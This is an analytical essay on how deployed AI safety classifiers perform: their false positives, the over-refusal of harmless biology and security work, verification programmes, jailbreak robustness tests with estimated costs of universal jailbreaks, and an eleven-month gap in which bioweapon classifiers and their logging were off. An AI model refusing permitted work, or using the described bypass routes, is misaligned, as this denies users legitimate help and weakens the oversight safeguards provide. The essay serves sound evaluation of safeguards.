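Anthropic gives similar examples from medicine. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. The company therefore chose a very broad classifier and expected many false positives, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months.

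This was clearly a good trade for anyone who never asks about biology, and it was less bad for biologists than it sounds. The LessWrong commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls the new safeguards overeager but points out that Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before. Biologists were therefore no worse off than if Fable 5 had not been released, though they lost whatever an unrestricted Fable 5 would have added to their work. Anthropic's defence relies on the comparison with no release, which becomes less persuasive the longer the block lasts.

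### What fallback saves

A false positive does much less harm when a fallback model answers instead of the request being refused. On GPQA Diamond, answers from Opus 4.8 recovered almost 38 points that refusals would have lost. API developers who haven't set up the fallback don't get this benefit.

Fallback probably recovers less on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work with checkable results, Fable 5's safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The gap of about five points is only a rough estimate of the loss, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others.

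Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* has a cleaner comparison, since it tests the same model on the same coding test with different safeguards. The model scored 60.9% as Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% as Fable 5.1, whose cybersecurity safeguards diverted some tasks to Opus 4.8. The classifiers therefore lowered the score by about a twelfth, even though coding isn't one of the blocked subjects.

In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a much smaller gap for the next version on a test of scientific research tasks, 75.3% against 74.6%. The tests differ, so we can't conclude that the classifiers improved. For cybersecurity and protein design, where the gap should be largest, the same comparison includes only the Mythos score.

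Visible fallback also lets users know what they are getting. Fortune (2026) reported that a different safeguard drew a backlash within hours of Fable 5's launch because it quietly weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. A user who received a deliberately poor answer could have relied on it or blamed the model. By autumn, Anthropic listed a narrow set of AI development tasks among those that trigger visible fallback.

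### What the August retraining changed

Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August 2026, after asking experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules. The change mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result, and healthcare professionals doing clinical work. Anthropic still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

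The 85% fall in biology fallbacks could therefore have brought little or no improvement for researchers. Suppose the launch classifier blocked 100 biology requests, 90 of them everyday questions and 10 from professional research. An 85% reduction leaves 15 blocks, which could be all 10 research requests and 5 of the everyday questions.

In August, Anthropic described the 85% figure as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks across its products, but in September it described it as the fall in how often the safeguards fired on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. The two measures would be the same only if researchers' requests made up very little of the traffic, or if the test left them out. Either way, we can learn little from the figure about the people who still can't use the model for their work.

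### Cybersecurity: the same request from both sides

Defenders' requests resemble attackers' partly because defenders often need to try an attack to find out whether a weakness in their software is real. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls it a major challenge to make safeguards for this work both strong and precise enough.

On 16 April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.7 with classifiers that block cybersecurity requests in real time, according to the security site AppSec Santa (2026). The classifiers blocked the site's writer from asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about a worm that targeted Claude Code.

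Fable 5's restrictions were wider, and they soon widened further. Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had reported a way around its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the classifier also flagged more of programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

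Anthropic argues for accepting this because cyberattacks are profitable, so attackers will work hard to get past the classifiers. With a wide safety margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary usually reaches only routine material. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It said it knew this would frustrate users, but wanted to make the rest of the model's abilities widely available.

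Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, saying that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. False positives therefore also cost Anthropic business, which gives it a reason to reduce them.

With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic promised Claude Code users about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from changing the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities but not to write code that exploits them, so some requests that the old classifier correctly blocked under its rules are now permitted. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Anthropic still redirects penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.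 It also says Fable 5.1's safeguards are more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

Drawing a line between finding a weakness and exploiting it causes problems for defenders. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to their own product. It found a problem that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer also complains that they couldn't check whether published attack code would work against the company's service. GLM 5.3, an openly downloadable model, confirmed the problem and helped fix it.

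This is a single angry account, but it fits Anthropic's description of its own policy. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said that safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". The engineer argues that criminals will just use models without safeguards. This is a strong objection to blocking simple tasks, since a weaker model was evidently good enough for this one, but it is less convincing for complex attacks, where the best models may offer criminals something they can't get elsewhere.

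### Getting an exemption

Anthropic's answer to legitimate security workers is its Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the classifiers for people it has vetted. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers, with the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
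| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, but reviews are running late |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None; reviewed with the US government |

Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations have to confirm security measures, such as replacing, at least every seven days, the keys their software uses to reach Claude. Red Team applicants also need background checks and evidence of their work. Anthropic warns that the classifiers may block some permitted tasks even after approval.

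The burden is heaviest for small firms and people working alone. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access by showing a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Independent researchers who write exploits can't apply for that tier.

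Users also lose some privacy. The engineer who switched to GLM 5.3 objected to handing over an ID and to losing any exemption from data retention, though Anthropic lets organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models keep it for internal work. The launch rules for Fable 5 required Anthropic to keep all business traffic for 30 days, including traffic from customers who never asked about security. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on those terms because it would have had to hand over its secret questions. Anthropic has since developed a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure.

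In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares the program to the checks banks run on their customers, with extra scrutiny for anyone in a high-risk category. The comparison is a good one because banks' checks also fall mostly on honest people, and a bank has little reason to risk accepting an unusual customer. Helton isn't sure whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection from lawsuits.

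OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and it isn't available in some regions. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on the stronger Astra, which requires Daybreak Red. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

Mistakes in such a system are hard for applicants to fix. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company says they passed the identity check but were still refused access, with no way to appeal. Anthropic's program had approved the same person instantly. OpenAI has separately admitted that a technical error in its verification process removed access from some Daybreak Blue users, who had to apply again.

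Biologists have had fewer options. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Claude models with safeguards designed for research. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would get access within weeks. By September it had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government, but only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By November researchers could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. OpenAI also has an access programme for biologists, but Google doesn't appear to have published rules for a similar one.

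### What audits of over-refusal measure

OpenAI tells Daybreak users to expect both classifier blocks and trained refusals, but testers often can't tell the two apart. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, for example, reports that some newer models score lower on biology tests than older ones in the same family because companies have added safeguards. Either classifier blocks or trained refusals could lower the scores.

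The tests of Fable 5 are more useful here because Anthropic's system records when a classifier intervenes. Artificial Analysis found that classifiers intervened on about 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. This figure predates the August and September revisions, so it no longer describes what users experience.

For trained refusals alone, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models that they ran themselves. They used two language models as judges and measured how often each of the 21 refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. On OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts are written to look dangerous, the results included:

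| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. Airavata refused the most harmless prompts and was still fairly unsafe, while Qwen did well on both measures. So frequent refusals don't make a model safe, and removing a company's classifiers wouldn't remove its false positives. Trained refusals can block more harmless prompts than classifiers do. Sharma and colleagues allowed their classifiers to add at most five percentage points of refusals on the same benchmark, while the models in this audit differed by 40. Many of the audited models are small and old, though, and the best current models may refuse far fewer harmless prompts.

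Trained refusals also block harmless prompts about some groups more often than others. On another test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. In an example from Al Hasan and Biswas, a related model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud of their Jewish heritage. Refusals in general can therefore affect some groups much more than others, though classifiers for dangerous subjects concentrate the mistaken refusals on particular professions.

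### Where classifiers are cheap

The claim that the classifiers do little to hinder users is true for most ordinary use, including writing, office work and general questions. It has probably also been true for everyday medical questions and school biology since August 2026, but the evidence for that comes from Anthropic's own tests. For programming, the effect depends on how often the work involves security. The five-point loss on Fable 5.1's coding test is large enough for a developer to notice. The claim is false for virology, toxicology, drug design and penetration testing unless the user has an exemption, because the classifiers deliberately block much of that work.

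This makes the design view more plausible as an account of the companies' behaviour. A company that judges a classifier by its average cost will find it cheap, and the people who find it expensive are a small share of its customers. How expensive it is for them remains uncertain, mainly because companies haven't published these figures:

- The share of requests blocked in each subject, with the number of requests in that subject. OpenAI already runs a topic classifier on every conversation, so it could count them easily.
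- The share of those blocks that were mistakes. If reviewers checked 1,000 randomly chosen blocks, they could estimate this to within about three percentage points, though they would disagree about some borderline cases.
- Scores for the restricted and unrestricted versions of a model on the same biology and security tasks, with and without fallback.
- The number of people who apply for exemptions, how many succeed, and how long they wait, broken down by country and size of organisation.

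Companies would also need to distinguish a fall in interventions caused by fewer mistakes from one caused by looser rules. One way is to run the old and new classifiers on the same requests and judge both by the same definition of what they should block.

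## Whether a deployed classifier is a working safeguard

The burden on biologists and security workers is justified only if the classifiers work, and deploying a classifier doesn't show that it works. Determined attackers might get past it in an afternoon, some of a company's traffic might never go through it, or the people it blocks might get the same help elsewhere. As of late 2026, there is fairly good evidence about how well classifiers resist attack. Most of what we know about gaps in coverage comes from one embarrassing disclosure, and there is hardly any direct evidence about whether classifiers reduce harm.

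### Anthropic's attacks on its own classifiers

Between 20 April and 11 September 2026, Anthropic ran bug bounties in which people tried to get past its biological weapons classifiers. It also built an automated attacker and tested it on the same eight questions and the same three generations of production classifiers. Anthropic reported in October that the automated attacker had beaten the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier generation, and matched it in the other. The attacker took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

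This is a strong result because Anthropic compared the system with the best human submission. The 24 comparisons aren't independent, since a method that works on one generation of classifier may well work on the next. But even if we count only the eight questions, a system evenly matched with the best human submission would win all eight about once in 256 tries.

An automated attacker is also a better test than a bounty. The testers in Cunningham and colleagues' programme found so few serious vulnerabilities that luck could explain much of the difference between designs. Anthropic can now run the same attacker against every new classifier before release and see whether it takes longer to break than the last one, without recruiting testers or waiting for them to think of an attack.

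But the result should also lower our confidence in the classifiers. An automated system took less than two days to find weaknesses that months of bounties had missed. Earlier bounties measured robustness in hours of human work, which means much less if an attacker can automate that work. Anthropic is unlikely to be the only organisation that can build such a system. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

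It is unclear how serious the new weaknesses are. Anthropic plans to publish a fuller account, but its October update doesn't cover how complete the answers were, whether one method worked on all eight questions, or how much computing power the system used. Beating the best human could mean getting a complete answer where people had got half of one, or only a fifth of one instead of a tenth, which would hardly help anyone. Anthropic writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

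### How much effort outsiders need

Government testers have found that some systems are now much harder to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes biological misuse tests of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. AISI still got through, as it had with every system it had tested. Its jailbreaks drew forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

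The improvement followed several changes, including new kinds of refusal training, real-time monitors such as Anthropic's, and more effort to find and repair jailbreaks. We therefore can't say how much of the seven hours was due to classifiers. The improvement was also mostly limited to biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

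For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models. It then estimated how much money someone with its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
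| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the domains tested, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, so probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, so probably over $14,000 |

The Gemini result is a good reason not to assume that a deployed classifier protects a model. Google had activation probes running in Gemini by January 2026, and six months later FAR.AI could still break a Gemini model for a few hundred dollars. The probes Google has described screen only for cyberattack requests, so they may have been irrelevant to failures in chemistry or biology. Still, anyone who knew only that Google had deployed a safety classifier would probably have overestimated how hard the model was to break.

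AISI has broken every system it tested, while FAR.AI failed to break two. These results are compatible because AISI's experts can invent new attacks, whereas FAR.AI's tools recombine known ones, and FAR.AI held some of those back. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The leaderboard's prices assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models expertise increased the number of working jailbreaks about tenfold.

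The more recent *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, lists the chance that a single attack gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, it is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can try more than once, however. If an attacker made 50 independent attempts at these rates, at least one would succeed about half the time against Astra and 95% of the time against Gemini. Real attempts are not independent, and the AI company might ban the account well before the fiftieth. An attacker's real chances therefore depend heavily on whether anyone reviews the account.

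Outsiders can test a model before release only if the company lets them. Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, that AISI seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. Yet Anthropic left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

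### Eleven months without the biology classifiers

AI companies pay people to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the results in training. In May 2025 Anthropic released its first model with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where Anthropic collects this feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details.

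The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use but also set on traffic from these platforms. It turned off both blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught, so no suspicious exchange reached a reviewer.

Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these workers. Anthropic acknowledged that many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about, individuals or small groups with limited resources. The great majority of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with the model instead of just rating fixed answers. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role (attacking the model to find its weaknesses) would have been enough.

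To check whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the period and flag harmful biology. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
| Other red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
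| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few of the conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were too short to give serious help with a weapon.

That conclusion is plausible, but staff read only 30 of about 378 red-teaming transcripts, even though red-teaming was the job Anthropic had named as a way to gain access. A malicious red-teamer would have been hard to spot, because asking for dangerous biology was part of the work. Even if none of the 30 transcripts involved misuse, a sample that small can't rule out misuse in up to about one in ten of the rest.

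Sonnet 5 also read only the human side of each conversation, and Anthropic's research had found that harmful exchanges are easier to recognise when the AI's answer is included. On the other hand, people who faced no classifier had less reason to disguise their requests.

The gap still existed in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The report listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers as one of the protections, but about 50,000 people had exemptions without any vetting by Anthropic. The company has since raised its assessment of the February risk to low and admits that it hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

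In another failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

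Anthropic found no harm from the eleven-month gap, but The Next Web called it the most serious thing in Anthropic's risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, argued that a safety-critical control that fails for eleven months and stops its own logging is not a minor incident, whatever the outcome.

Zvi and Anthropic were both more worried about what else might be wrong. Anthropic said the discovery made other unknown problems of this kind more likely. Zvi added that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there was a good chance they had avoided them altogether instead of finding a jailbreak. No rival has published a comparable account of its own safeguards, so we can't tell whether Anthropic's coverage is worse than other companies' or Anthropic is just more open about its failures.

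### The drawback of a separate layer

The gap arose because a company can turn off a classifier for chosen users, which also made classifiers easy to adopt. A company that can exempt trusted customers can also exempt the wrong people by mistake. A software flag can't remove the refusals trained into a model, so workers on the feedback platforms presumably still encountered them, but refusals alone had already proved weak against jailbreaks.

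Anthropic could have noticed the gap quite easily. The 133 million exchanges over eleven months averaged about 400,000 a day. In a month-long trial, Anthropic's newer system flagged about 0.05% of ordinary queries, a rate that would produce around 200 flags a day on this traffic. The true number might have been quite different, since people testing a model don't ask ordinary questions, but it would not have been zero. Counting flags separately for each source of traffic would have revealed a source with none within days. A company could also send a forbidden test request through every route each day and confirm that the system blocks it.

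Neither check requires a better classifier. According to the design view, classifiers spread partly because teams could measure them, but Anthropic, at least, had measured the classifier much more carefully than the software that controlled when it ran.

The gap also affects the adoption dates. Customers got a default safeguard with Claude Opus 4, 111 days after the first constitutional classifiers paper. If the standard is a classifier that runs on all the traffic it should, Anthropic took at least 14 months, and for most of that time it didn't know that some traffic was going unchecked.

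### What blocked attempts can show

Anthropic's best evidence so far of actual misuse is *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In a statement quoted in Zimmermann's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (2026), Anthropic said that no company had previously shared public evidence of possible misuse for biological weapons.

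One of the biology cases shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. According to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026), someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more dangerous, and Anthropic's systems blocked the request.

The block may well have been right, because research like this could be dangerous whoever does it. But people who apply for grants are usually scientists who expect a funder to examine their plans, and a scientist can write an application without Claude. The classifier stopped Claude from helping, but we can't tell whether it stopped or even delayed the research.

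Several of the hacking operations had already done serious damage when Anthropic disrupted them. A Russian espionage group had targeted more than 20 organisations and stolen over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. In another case, a criminal used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack further victims. Anthropic's threat intelligence team identified these operations. Such work often involves looking for patterns across many requests, because individual steps in a hacking campaign can look harmless. Blocking classifiers hadn't prevented these operations, though they may have prevented others that never got far enough to investigate.

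Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, which have its strongest cybersecurity safeguards. Working classifiers could explain this, but so could limited access. Customers could use Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months, and Mythos was open only to selected users. The attackers also did a great deal with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, so they may not have needed a better model.

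The number of blocked requests is a poor measure of harm prevented even when some of the people behind them are dangerous. Suppose a classifier blocks N people who mean harm. Then

harm prevented = N × (p₀ − p₁) × H,

where p₀ is the chance that such a person would succeed with the model's help, p₁ is the chance that they succeed anyway after the block, and H is the harm from one success. If a blocked person gets equally good help from another model, p₁ equals p₀ and the classifier has prevented nothing, however large N is. Companies don't know p₀ or p₁. They don't know N either, because most of their flags are probably false positives.

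A worse classifier can even have a higher count than a better one, because every harmless biology question it flags adds to the total. A classifier known to be hard to beat may also discourage serious attackers from trying, which leaves it fewer attempts to block.

The classifiers may still be valuable despite this uncertainty, because H could be enormous. Anthropic estimates, in a passage that Zvi quotes, that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A safeguard that cut this risk by a hundredth would be worth billions of dollars a year. Nobody could detect a reduction that small by counting attacks, so the case for these classifiers will probably always depend more on estimates than on observed results.

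### Models that run without a classifier

Classifiers offer little protection for open-weight models, because users can run the models without a classifier. AISI reports that users can also cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that the developer can't patch weaknesses in copies it no longer controls. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

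This matters more as the gap between open and closed models narrows. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer figure holds, open models as good at hacking as Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. A writer at ai.rud.is thought in August that the open model GLM 5.3 was already as capable as Mythos 5. These estimates concern hacking, and the gap in biology could be different.

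A classifier on a closed model can therefore delay misuse but can't prevent it permanently. AISI calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", meaning the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it easily. Its value depends on what defenders do in that time. Software companies can fix many vulnerabilities in six months, especially if they get the best models first. Six months is much less useful against a new pathogen, since building up vaccine production and disease monitoring takes years.

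The most promising safeguard for open models is to remove some harmful material from the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous skill but keeps useful ones. AISI cites early evidence that this is possible, but it isn't yet clear how precise or effective it is. If it works, the protection would be part of the model itself, whereas classifiers were convenient because they were separate from the model.

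Attackers may not need an open model. At FAR.AI's prices, someone Claude refuses could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for less than a video game costs. So the classifiers on the best-protected models matter most for abilities that less-protected models lack.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

Defenders of classifiers can accept most of this, because they think classifiers need only make attacks slow and difficult enough for the company to find and fix weaknesses before anyone makes much use of them. They don't claim that any single layer is unbreakable. Anthropic's other layers include bug bounties, searches for jailbreaks already in circulation, offline monitoring and threat intelligence.

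Anthropic also treats some jailbreaks as more severe than others. According to Quartz (2026), it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale that scores jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how widely they work, how easy they are to weaponise and how easy they are to discover. By that standard, a leaked answer to one question needs fixing but doesn't prove that the safeguard has failed.

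The argument that classifiers help by making attacks slow and expensive is convincing for amateurs. The second system that AISI tested took an expert more than seven hours to break, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The argument is less convincing for organised groups. A criminal gang or a state could easily spend $14,000 or pay a specialist for a week, and an automated attacker could reduce the work further.

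The argument about repair depends on who finds a weakness first. After the Amazon researchers' report in June, Fable 5 was offline for almost three weeks before Anthropic restored it with a new classifier. If an attacker can find a new method every two days and each repair takes a week or more, the attacker will usually have one that still works.

The company has a large advantage over outside attackers because it can attack its own classifiers as often as it likes, while an outsider's failed attempts trigger flags that can lead to a ban. Automated searches for a successful attack probably need many attempts, so they should be fairly easy to notice on a live service.

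That advantage disappears if nobody records the flags. This happened on the feedback platforms, where two layers that should have backed each other up failed together. Multiplying their separate failure rates would have badly overstated the protection.

Judging by its record, Anthropic fixes problems much faster than it notices them. It took several weeks and an outside warning to notice the stolen API key, then dealt with it within 90 minutes. Anthropic wants to have a system by 1 January 2027 that can investigate attacks with little or no human help, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products. Such a system might have caught the hacking operations sooner, but it would not necessarily notice that someone had switched off a classifier.
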